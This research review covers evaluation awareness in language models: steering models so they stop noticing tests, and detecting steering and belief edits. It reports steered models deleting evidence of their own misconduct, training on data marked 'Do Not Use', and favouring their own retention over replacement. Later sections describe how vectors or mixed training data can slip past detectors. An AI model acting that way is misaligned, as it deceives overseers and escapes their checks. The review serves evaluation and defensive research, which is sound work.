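Anthropic ran such an experiment before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and described it in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger during training. Anthropic suppressed features of this kind, along with vectors built from contrasting prompts. One vector contrasted an AI having a conversation with an AI being tested in a simulated one.

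The main test used 100 "honeypot" scenarios, which give the model a chance to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The table shows how often the model acted unethically in this test and two others.

| Test | Mentioned being tested, unsteered | Unethical actions, unsteered | Unethical actions, steered | Unethical actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
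| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

With most vectors, the rate of unethical actions in the honeypot scenarios was below the upper figure, at 5 per cent or less and often zero. The sabotage test had only 50 prompts, so "a few per cent" means one or a few cases. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering, and with some vectors it acted unethically in the honeypots more often than Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic concludes that awareness of tests explains some of the improvement during training, but that the model also improved in other ways.

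As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random features, scaled to the same length as the features of interest. These reduced the model's remarks about testing less than the features of interest did, and led to no unethical actions. This is good evidence that the results for the features of interest did not come only from disturbing the model. It is weaker evidence about the contrast vectors, because Anthropic did not scale those to a common length.

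In a further experiment, another model ran longer simulated conversations from 50 sets of instructions. Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature, or a vector that contrasted fictional scenarios with real ones, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The steered model followed harmful instructions more often, but it did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own.

### Results from later models

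Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.6. Its February 2026 system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing evaluation awareness led to "modest increases" in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Hugo Bowne-Anderson's summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports that steering made Claude Mythos Preview cooperate more with misuse and harmful instructions, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even when steered, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than the unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

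Anthropic reports in its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and describes the effects of this awareness on behaviour as "only modest" so far. The pattern is fairly consistent from Sonnet 4.5 onwards, but all of these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

### Three explanations for a change in behaviour

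Suppose a model misbehaves more often after an evaluator uses a steering vector to suppress the model's belief that it is being tested. The belief may have been restraining the model, but the vector may also have reduced something else, such as caution, or damaged the model's reasoning. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Steering away from "this is a test" | Steering towards it | A random vector of the same length |
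|---|---|---|---|
| The belief restrains the model | More misbehaviour | Less misbehaviour | Little change |
| The vector also carries caution | More misbehaviour | Less misbehaviour | Little change |
| Steering damages the model | Some change | Often a similar change | A similar change |

Steering in both directions and adding random vectors can therefore help identify damage, but neither can distinguish a changed belief from reduced caution. For example, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature could make a model less suspicious of both an artificial scenario and a genuine instruction to do something harmful. The model might then follow the instruction whether or not it still believed it was in a test.

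Individual transcripts don't settle the question either. In one honeypot, the steered Sonnet 4.5 deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have weakened the model's reasoning. In another scenario, the model used private data marked "Do Not Use" to train a classifier, while stating that this broke the rules. It still understood the rule, so its reasoning had not failed completely, but the vector could have made it care less about breaking the rule.

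### A rate that fell in both directions

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard these experiments can be to interpret. It gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a company considers replacing one AI system with another that scores slightly higher on average. Each model advised the company twice, once as the system in use and once as its possible replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommended keeping the current system in the first role and replacing it in the second. A model that judged only by the scores, which don't change between roles, would give the same advice both times and have a rate of zero.

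Some models wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. If they were hiding a bias because of this, suppressing their awareness of being tested should raise the measured rate of bias, and strengthening that awareness should lower it. Migliarini and colleagues tried both on two models, following Hua and colleagues' method.

| Model | No steering | Steered away from "this is a test" | Steered towards it |
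|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | 56.7% | 56.2% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 33.2% | 22.4% | 27.0% |

In Qwen, both directions lowered the rate. Let r₀ be the rate without steering, r₋ the rate when steering away from the belief and r₊ the rate when steering towards it. Then

d = (r₋ − r₊)/2 and s = (r₋ + r₊)/2 − r₀

divide the result into a part that reverses with the direction of steering, d, and a part that both directions share, s. If awareness of a test makes the model hide its bias, d should be positive. For Qwen, d is −2.3 points and s is −8.5 points. Most of the fall is therefore common to both directions, and the small remainder has the wrong sign. An evaluator who had steered only towards the belief would have seen a fall of 6.2 points, just as expected, and might have credited it to the belief.

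Either damage or chance could explain the shared fall. Qwen's unsteered rate had a standard deviation of 14.9 points across five runs, which is larger than either fall, so Migliarini and colleagues urge caution. Adding the statement "This is an evaluation" to the prompt lowered Qwen's rate by 13.5 points to 19.7 per cent. This fits the idea that awareness reduces the bias, but the drop is also smaller than the standard deviation.

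Nemotron's results are easier to explain as an effect of belief. Its rate varied much less between runs, and it fell sharply only when Migliarini and colleagues steered the model towards the belief. This steering also raised the share of outputs with phrases about being tested from 0.8 to 5.2 per cent. Steering the other way barely changed that share, perhaps because there was so little awareness to suppress. If the belief had room to move in only one direction, that could also produce a shared fall without any damage. But Migliarini and colleagues don't mention a random vector in their account of the steering, so part of Nemotron's fall may have had another cause.

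They conclude that test awareness probably did not distort their measurements, because suppressing it did not raise the rate in either model. This inference is reasonable, but the evidence is weak. Qwen's results varied too much to reveal a moderate rise, and Nemotron may have had almost no test awareness for the steering to suppress.

### Different concepts, similar effects

A vector that clearly changes evaluation awareness may do so through another concept. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared features related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) with features related to scheming (hiding one's goals). The sycophancy features concerned what evaluators would want, whether the model had an audience and how someone would rate its answer. The scheming features concerned getting caught, protecting goals and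 how an answer would affect future training.

To measure test awareness in GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, Baek and colleagues told it to use type hints only if it suspected a test. They wrote half of their programming requests in the style of AI researchers, with technical vocabulary and citations, and half in the style of ordinary users. Strengthening the sycophancy features increased the model's measured awareness of being tested about as much as strengthening the scheming features did.

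This makes it hard for evaluators to know what they are suppressing when they steer a model. A vector that reduces awareness of being tested might do so by reducing the model's concern about its ratings or about getting caught. Either change could alter the model's behaviour even if its belief about being tested stayed the same. Baek and colleagues conclude that current methods can't distinguish sycophancy from scheming in this setting.

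Their measure leaves another possibility open. It is an F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of answers with type hints that were responses to researchers) and recall R (the share of researchers' requests that received type hints):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

With 50 requests in each style, a model that always used type hints would score 0.67 (P = 0.5, R = 1) without telling the styles apart. If the original score was below 0.67, a vector could raise it just by making type hints more common. Two unrelated sets of features could then have similar effects for a reason that has little to do with awareness.

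Baek and colleagues also suggest that models that recognise a test may sometimes misbehave to produce results that researchers will find interesting. In that case, suppressing awareness of the test would reduce misbehaviour, so evaluators can't assume that awareness always makes a model look safer than it is.

### When a sentence works better than a vector

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* compares steering a model with telling it whether it is in a test. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B on documents about a fictional series of models that put the symbol § in an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. They then trained the model to stop discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning, so that the symbol served as a visible marker of its unstated belief that it was being tested.

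The researchers told the model that it belonged to the fictional series, then either added a sentence to the prompt or steered the model with a vector based on Hua and colleagues' 16 pairs. For five of the 14 sets of prompts, the table gives the percentage of answers that contained the marker.

| Prompts | No change | Told it is in a test | Steered towards a test | Told it is not in a test | Told it is in use | Steered towards use |
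|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 98.3 | 90.6 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 63.2 | 83.3 | 62.6 | 0.9 | 61.0 | 37.9 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Test recognition (EvalAwareBench) | 11.7 | 70.8 | 56.4 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| Real users' requests (WildChat) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 0.9 |

Telling the model that it was not being tested brought the marker below 1 per cent on all 14 sets, whereas the vector left it at 90.6 per cent on general knowledge questions. But telling the model that a business customer was using it had less effect than the vector on every set. The researchers point out that someone can test a model that is already in use, so telling it about the customer doesn't rule out a test.

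The comparison probably favours prompts. The model had learned a rule about when to write the symbol, so a sentence stating whether its condition holds may be enough to trigger or block the rule. The model might still detect the signs of a test.

On a separate set of reasoning questions, the chosen vector strength reduced the marker from 98.1 to 46.6 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. Increasing the strength by about a sixth reduced the marker to 29.6 per cent but also lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. At that strength, damage to the model becomes a more plausible explanation for any change in its behaviour.

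Steering with this vector changed the model's belief, but the vector did not reliably show what the unsteered model believed. On real users' requests, a probe that used the vector just before the model began reasoning predicted the marker no better than chance (it scored 0.477, where 0.5 is random guessing).

### The case for steering, and the objections

The argument for steering is that without it, evaluators may trust a score distorted by the model's awareness of being tested. In the file-deletion scenario, the unsteered Sonnet 4.5 refused without mentioning a test. Suppressing a vector related to testing changed its decision, which suggests that awareness may have influenced the refusal, although an evaluator who only read the transcripts would have had no reason to suspect it.

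Steering can serve as a stress test. If a vector makes a safe-looking model misbehave and random vectors don't, the evaluator has a reason to investigate further, even before knowing the cause. But nobody will use the steered model, so the 8 or 9 per cent figure is not a good estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would act unethically outside a test.

It is harder to rule out that the vectors also represent caution or ethics. Anthropic replies that its contrasting prompts mention neither good nor bad behaviour, and that its features don't appear to represent ethics directly. It also examined 1,000 unsteered responses from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Among those that didn't mention a test, the strength of the awareness features predicted unethical actions slightly better than chance. This suggests a weak connection between the features and behaviour even without steering, but general suspicion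 could explain it just as well as a belief about tests.

When steering has no effect, the result is also open to doubt, because the vector may not have removed the belief. Evaluators can try several vectors and check whether the model mentions testing less often, as Anthropic did. Checking for these remarks is much less useful with a model that rarely makes them. Training a marker into a copy of the model would give a more direct check, but it might change how the copy recognises tests.

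Steering can still be useful even if prompts can move the belief further than vectors, because a model may not believe what a prompt tells it. When Baek and colleagues told ordinary models that they were talking to real users, the models still classified between 15 and 55 per cent of conversations as tests. Steering with a vector doesn't rely on persuading the model in words. Using both methods would be more informative than using either alone. A prompt and a vector are unlikely to have the same side effects, so if both changed the model's behaviour in the same way, the belief would be a more likely cause.

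More realistic tests would avoid most of these problems because they leave the model unaltered, with no steering vector whose side effects need explaining. Anthropic also calls for such tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, argues that some existing tests already come close, because they give the model too little context to tell them from ordinary use. Sonnet 4.5 improved on those too, which suggests that awareness of being tested was not the main reason for its better scores. But realistic tests are hard to build for rare, high-stakes situations, and a model may learn to recognise even realistic tests. Until better tests exist, evaluators can use steering to help decide which ones to replace first, starting with those whose results change most when awareness is suppressed.

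## Detecting that a belief has been altered

An evaluator who steers a model to stop it recognising a test needs the model not to detect the steering, because steering is itself a strong sign of a test. Users, however, would want the model or an outside check to reveal that someone had altered the model's beliefs. Current models detect steering only some of the time, and the more reliable outside checks require access to a model's activations or weights.

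### Asking the model

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models can tell when a researcher adds a concept to their activations. To make a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the vector, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

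A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently answered yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before writing the word for it. The last condition matters because steering makes a model more likely to write about the concept. In one trial, the model denied an injection, wrote "amphitheaters" for no apparent reason, and only then reported an injection, which it could have inferred from its own text.

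Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials when the injection was at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the production models reported detecting a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain its successes.

Failures depended partly on the vector's strength. The model usually failed to detect a weak vector, and a strong one could determine the whole answer. Sometimes the model denied the injection while showing its effect, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

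The explanation at the start also helped. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 42 per cent of 50 trials with an injection and 20 per cent of trials without one. Only two of the 50 answers given after an injection suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

### Signals that fade before the answer

A model can detect more than its answers show. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added concept vectors to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They removed the vector before asking about it. The first exchange was the same in every trial, so the model could not infer the injection from odd text. Because the steering had also ended, its only evidence was what its attention layers had stored about the earlier tokens.

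The injection alone raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. The researchers then added a document that explained how stored information reaches later tokens and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. This raised the probability to 39.9 per cent with an injection and 0.8 per cent without one.

To see where the signal went, they used the logit lens, which works like the Jacobian lens but without the fitted matrix.

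The vector entered at layers 21 to 42 of 64, but the signal for "yes" did not appear until about layer 48. The probability of "yes" approached 100 per cent around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. A researcher who reads the layers before that fall can therefore see a signal that rarely reaches the model's answer.

Training may have taught models to suppress their detection of injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that models lack the circuit that detects injections before conversational training, and that removing the directions associated with refusal improves detection. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, this removal raised the detection rate in one Gemma model from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and the false positive rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent. These results fit the idea that models learn to deny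 having unusual abilities, although nobody has shown that the same mechanism causes the late drop in Qwen.

The effect varies widely with the prompt and the model. Qwen was most accurate, at 84 per cent, when the prompt contained meaningless filler and a vague question about whether a concept seemed "particularly salient". Telling it, wrongly, that someone had retrained its weights worked about as well as correctly describing the injection, so the model probably could not identify the kind of change. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document about introspection lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent.

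There is also some doubt about what the model detects. Injections barely changed Qwen's answers to plain factual questions but shifted its answers to confusing ones, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?", by up to 25.8 points. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that models cannot reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matched change to the input text. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), which tested 821 concepts on two much larger open models, argues that a model can detect an injection without identifying its content. If so, a model steered towards Sydney might report that something is unusual but not that its belief about Australia's capital has changed.

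### Training models to notice steering

Models can learn to detect steering much more reliably. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (*Steering Awareness*, 2025) fine-tuned seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report whether someone had added a vector and which concept it encoded. They built the vectors much as Lindsey did, but subtracted the average for 152 neutral words, such as "table" and "chair". They added each vector at the last token of the prompt, again about two-thirds of the way through the model.

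The training set covered 500 concepts at six strengths. In half of the detection examples, the model had to name the concept. In the others, it had to reject a wrong suggestion about the concept, ignore a random vector of the same length, or report that nothing had happened. An equal number of ordinary instructions helped preserve the model's other abilities. The table shows results, as percentages of steered trials, for 121 concepts outside the training set.

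| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Named the concept after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9 | 95.5 | 71.2 |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8 | 94.8 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 90.8 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7 | 86.9 | 68.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6 | 85.5 | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1 | 43.3 | 29.1 |

None of the trained models reported steering in the 125 clean trials of this test, which is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 2.4 per cent. In further tests on Gemma, false positives reached 4 to 6 per cent when the researchers varied the token position, and the model wrongly classified 6 per cent of random vectors as concepts.

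Text could also mislead Gemma about which concept it had detected. When the prompt suggested a different concept from the one in the vector, Gemma still named the right one 89 per cent of the time. This fell to 70 per cent when the surrounding context was also about the wrong concept.

### Why strength and direction matter

A simple statistical model explains when detection should be possible. Suppose that, across similar prompts, the activation h at one layer follows a normal distribution with average μ and covariance matrix Σ. Steering changes it to h′ = h + αv. If the detector knows v, the best test calculates

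s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h′ − μ)

and reports steering when s is above a threshold. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway.

Without steering, s has an average of 0. With steering, its average is αvᵀΣ⁻¹v. In both cases its standard deviation is √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), so the signal-to-noise ratio is

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above 0 allows 1 per cent false positives. The test catches a fraction 1 − Φ(2.33 − SNR) of steered cases, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This is 9 per cent for an SNR of 1, 37 per cent for 2 and 95 per cent for 4. Detection should therefore rise steeply over a narrow range of strengths. In Gemma it rose from 0 per cent at α = 0.5 to 56 per cent at α = 1 and 94 per cent at α = 2. These figures are averages over many concepts, so they support the formula only roughly.

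The same mathematics shows why a detector can miss vectors unlike those in its training. If the detector has learned to look for v but the operator adds u instead, the average of s moves by

αvᵀΣ⁻¹u.

This is zero when u and v are perpendicular by this measure, however strong the steering is.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested this by building vectors for the concepts with other methods and scaling them to the same length as the training vectors. Gemma detected 91 per cent of the vectors from a logistic regression probe, which had a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the training vectors. It detected 64 per cent of those from ridge regression (similarity 0.70), but only 1 per cent of those from principal component analysis (0.29). The model had learned to recognise a family of directions rather than any disturbance, so someone who wanted to avoid detection could choose a method that builds vectors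 in other directions.

It is unclear whether such a model would notice a belief edit. A vector that makes a model believe Australia's capital is Sydney is the difference between activations for Sydney and for Canberra, whereas the training vectors contrast a concept with household objects. Subtracting the Canberra activations may remove much of what makes the vector recognisable as a city. A researcher could first measure the cosine similarity between the two kinds of vector, but would still need to test detection directly.

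### Detection without resistance

Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested whether a model that notices steering corrects for it. They took 150 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and paired each correct answer with a plausible wrong one. They built a vector for each wrong answer and added it at six strengths from 4 to 32. The next table gives the percentage of trials in which the model produced the wrong answer, averaged over the strengths.

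| Model | Before detection training | After detection training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2 | 28.6 |

All five models gave the steered answer more often after training, by 4 to 25 points. This is partly because the original models became incoherent under strong steering. At the highest strength, 55 per cent of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's responses were incoherent, so it could have given the intended wrong answer in at most 45 per cent of trials. The trained models stayed coherent, and their coherent answers were disproportionately wrong.

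The results therefore don't show that noticing a vector makes a model easier to steer. Fine-tuning may also have weakened the models in ways unrelated to detection. Without any steering, the trained Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23 per cent of harmful requests, up from 1 per cent before training. Comparing these models with others fine-tuned for the same time on ordinary data would help separate the effect of learning to detect vectors from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

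How detection works may explain why it doesn't protect the model from steering. In Gemma, the later layers gradually turned different concept vectors towards one shared direction, which led the model to report steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that this signal affects the report without cancelling the vector's effect on other answers. Training a model to answer correctly while being steered might work better, but they did not try it.

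Detection training also reduced some of the models' other abilities, though less in the Qwen models than in Gemma. Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.9 to 51.1 per cent, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 82.8 to 13.0. Shrinking the learned weight changes to 90 per cent of their size did not reduce detection, and it raised the two scores to 58.0 and 33.2. At 70 per cent, the scores rose to 67.0 and 66.5, but the model detected only 77 per cent of injections.

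### Noticing altered messages

Text planted in a model's earlier messages can also alter its beliefs, because the model normally treats those messages as its own. Wang and colleagues tested whether models notice when someone else has written them. They used low-stakes questions, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games, and kept only those on which its preference was stable. They then planted text in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier answer.

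When the text opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 identified it as foreign in 9 to 35 per cent of cases, depending on where the text was. It never denied writing its own messages in this test. With the strongest prompting the researchers tried, it detected 95 per cent of altered reasoning. But warning models in advance also made them more likely to deny writing text that was theirs.

How often models detected planted reasoning depended heavily on its writing style. Claude models recognised the reasoning as foreign more often when another model had reworded it, but they were not consistently more likely to return to their original preference. Examples that imitated a model's own writing were harder to detect. In another test, software had accidentally left hidden formatting tags in messages from GPT-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence. Some apparent self-knowledge may therefore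 come from noticing editing errors.

Models also rarely mention an alteration unless asked. Wang and colleagues replaced single messages in existing conversations and asked 14 models to find them. Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.80, where guessing would score 0.5. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were the only ones that ever mentioned the replacement, and they seldom did. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier account of this research by Africa, Souly and colleagues, also describes models' ability to notice such changes as inconsistent and shallow.

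Steered messages may be even harder to recognise, because the model wrote them itself and they are probably closer to its usual style. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Lindsey planted the irrelevant answer "bread", and Opus 4.1 called it an accident. But when Lindsey also added a vector for bread to the activations before that answer, the model accepted it as intentional. So a vector that produces a false answer could also make that answer seem intended to the model.

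### Why a transcript may show nothing

A transcript records only a model's output, so "The capital of Australia is Sydney" reads the same whether it results from steering, an edit, training, a hidden prompt or an ordinary mistake. If a false claim is plausible and hard to check, the text may show no sign of error. Asking the model for reasons may not help either, since models can generate made-up explanations for altered answers.

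If steering is rare, a single suspicious answer still leaves it unlikely that a model has been steered. In the earlier illustration, steering raised the chance of "Sydney" from 5 to 95 per cent, so that answer multiplies the odds that the model has been steered by 0.95/0.05, or 19. If only one model in 1,000 is steered this way, the probability after seeing the answer is still just under 2 per cent. More answers would add evidence, but only on questions that steered and unsteered models answer differently. The calculation also requires knowing how an unsteered model would answer, which the transcript does not record.

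Outside checks need more information, and each has a different blind spot.

| Check | Access it needs | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run on the same text | Activations from the running model and an unaltered copy | Steering, and the layer where it starts | Steering that is inactive on that text |
| Distance from normal activations | Activations from the running model and from ordinary prompts | Strong or unusual vectors | Moderate vectors |
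| Weight comparison | Weights of the model and a trusted earlier copy | Edits and training | Steering, and often the meaning of a change |
| Edit classifier | Activations or output probabilities, plus examples of known edits | Edits to the facts it checks | Other facts and unfamiliar editing methods |
| Finetuning traces | Activations from the model before and after training | The subject of narrow training | Training mixed with ordinary text |

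### Comparing activations

The most direct check for steering runs the same text through the suspect model and an unaltered copy, then subtracts one set of activations from the other:

Δ = h(suspect) − h(clean).

The text has to include everything the suspect model wrote, since different words would also produce different activations. If the operator adds a vector αv at one layer, the difference in activations, Δ, is zero before that layer, apart from rounding errors, and equals αv at that layer. The comparison therefore shows where the steering starts and recovers the vector, which a researcher can compare with vectors for known concepts.

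Reading Δ at the first layer where it appears is better, because later layers transform it. In Fonseca Rivera and Africa's trained Gemma, the similarity between Δ and the shared detection direction rose from about 0.2 at the layer where they added the vector to about 0.75 at the last layer. By then, differences between concepts were harder to see.

This check can still miss a selective edit. SAKE intervenes only when a prompt seems to concern the edited fact, so comparing the models on questions about French cooking would not reveal an edit about Australia. SAKE also acts on the last layer, so a comparison that stops at the middle layers would miss the edit on every prompt.

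Without a clean run, a monitor can measure how far an activation is from normal. It collects activations from many ordinary prompts, calculates their average μ and covariance Σ, and scores each new activation by

D² = (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ).

This test doesn't require knowing the vector, but it is much less sensitive. If activations follow a normal distribution in 4,096 dimensions, D² averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91. Steering raises that average by SNR². An SNR of 4, which the test for a known vector would detect 95 per cent of the time, raises it by only 16. Raising it by two standard deviations would take an SNR of about 13.

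Real activations don't follow a normal distribution exactly, so these figures are approximate. An unusual prompt can also produce activations far from the average when nobody has altered them. Checking for particular vectors can make a monitor more sensitive, but like the trained models, it can then miss any direction it wasn't built to find.

### Comparing weights and tracing edits

Comparing a model's weights with a trusted copy shows which matrices editing or training has changed. It cannot detect steering, which leaves the weights unchanged. Ordinary updates also change the weights, so the harder task is to find out what a change does.

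A single ROME edit is unusually easy to interpret. Subtracting the original matrix from the edited one gives

W′ − W = Λ(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ,

where k₁ is the key for the edited subject. Every row of the result is a multiple of the same row, (C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ. Someone who estimates C from ordinary text can turn any non-zero row into a column and multiply it by C, which gives k₁ up to its scale. They can then compare this with the keys for possible subjects. If the closest match is the Eiffel Tower, they have probably found what the edit was about.

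Detecting an altered belief gets harder when MEMIT combines hundreds of edits in one update, because the keys for different facts mix. Changes made by training are even harder to detect, because training can change many matrices at once without a separate key for each fact.

Edits can also leave traces in a model's behaviour that someone can look for without the original weights. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trains a classifier on the model's last-layer activations and its 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. The method works partly because ROME and MEMIT make a model unusually confident about edited facts. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for GPT-J on two sets of facts. MEND and MALMEN train a second network to calculate the weight change.

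| Editing method | ZsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 |

The classifier needed only 126 training examples. It worked on further-trained versions of the same models, so a user can make practice edits in the original model and then check a version downloaded from elsewhere. But the user has to know which editing method was used, and the tests covered only successful edits in two old models. When the editing method was MALMEN, a classifier trained on ZsRE edits scored only 25.9 on CounterFact edits in GPT-J.

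Even the classifier's best score is less useful when edits are rare. On ROME's ZsRE edits, the classifier had a precision of 98.6 per cent and a recall of 97.4 per cent. If the test set contained equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, the classifier wrongly flagged about 1.4 per cent of the unedited ones. At that rate, in a model with one edited fact among 1,000, it would flag about 14 unedited facts along with the edited one. It would be more useful for choosing facts to investigate than for proving that someone had edited one.

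A similar method can look for beliefs that someone has changed through the prompt. *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) uses only the ten highest next-token probabilities, so it can work through a commercial service that provides those probabilities but not the model's activations. The method still needs training examples of both altered and unaltered prompts.

### Tracing narrow training

Training on many documents about one subject can affect a model even when it reads something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random web texts through models before and after such training. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference

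δ = average of h(after) − h(before)

at the middle layer. They then translated δ into related words and also used it as a steering vector. For a small Gemma model trained through SDF on false baking advice, the words included "Culinary". When they steered the model with δ and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about a method for baking cakes.

The researchers gave this information to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. Twenty of the models had learned false facts through SDF. After asking each model five questions, GPT-5 identified the broad subject or behaviour for 91 per cent of all 33 models. Without the activation differences, it did so for only 39 per cent, even after asking each model 50 questions.

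Identifying the subject of an altered belief is easier than identifying the false claim itself. GPT-5 scored at least four out of five for only 30 per cent of the models, and the higher grades for SDF models required identifying specific facts. A developer might therefore learn that someone had trained a model on cake baking, but not that it now believes cakes bake at 450°F.

The trace seems to come from the narrowness of the training set, which also makes SDF models bring up their subject too readily. Removing the difference along δ made the models worse at predicting their training documents and, in two of the three models tested, better at predicting ordinary text.

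Mixing in ordinary text greatly weakens the trace. When Minder and colleagues added one web page for every synthetic document, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject in the three small models they tested. The mixture also weakened the false belief considerably in one of these models, but much less in the other two.

Slocum and colleagues' SDF method uses the same one-to-one mixture, so a developer who follows it may unintentionally hide the training from this check. The adversarial truth probes that Slocum and colleagues tested may also miss an implanted claim about a plausible recent event.

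## How to test a belief edit for side effects

A test for side effects should find out what a belief edit changed besides its target. No published test does this fully for a steered fact, but most of the procedure below comes from studies of weight edits and SDF. Four parts are new proposals: a contradiction rate over linked questions, a score for the gap between a truth probe's output and what the model asserts, questions about the model's own confidence and sources, and the combination of four comparisons in one test.

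### Six sets of questions

The evaluator first writes a description of the changed world, as Slocum and colleagues do, to settle the correct answers before questioning the model. For the Australian example, the description could state that the whole federal government, including parliament, moved from Canberra to Sydney in 2019. The evaluator then writes six sets of questions.

| Set | Example | Right answer after the edit |
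|---|---|---|
| Target fact | What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney |
| Paraphrases | Is it true that Canberra is Australia's capital? | No |
| Consequences | Which city should I fly to for a debate in Australia's parliament? | Sydney |
| Nearby facts that stay fixed | What is the capital of New Zealand? | Wellington |
| Unrelated facts | What is the chemical symbol for gold? | Au |
| Confidence and sources | How sure are you that Sydney is the capital, and how do you know? | About as sure as for other capitals, with no invented source |

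The first five sets extend the usual measures for weight edits, which *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists as reliability, generalisation and locality.

Consequences take the most work to test. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) notes that benchmarks built on logical rules require laborious rule-writing and are hard to scale up. Some consequences have no agreed answer. In an example from Hase and colleagues, learning that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. The evaluator should therefore keep only the consequences that the description settles.

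Some test questions need a right answer other than the new one, because otherwise a model that has merely learned to say "Sydney" whenever Australia comes up would pass. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine weight-editing methods this way. One edit changed the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 95.6 per cent of the original CounterFact prompts, but also to 73.1 per cent of prompts ending in "is not", where that answer is wrong. True-or-false questions exposed a similar weakness in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which completed 86.0 per cent of prompts with the new answer but judged a statement containing that answer to be true only 31.2 per cent of the time.

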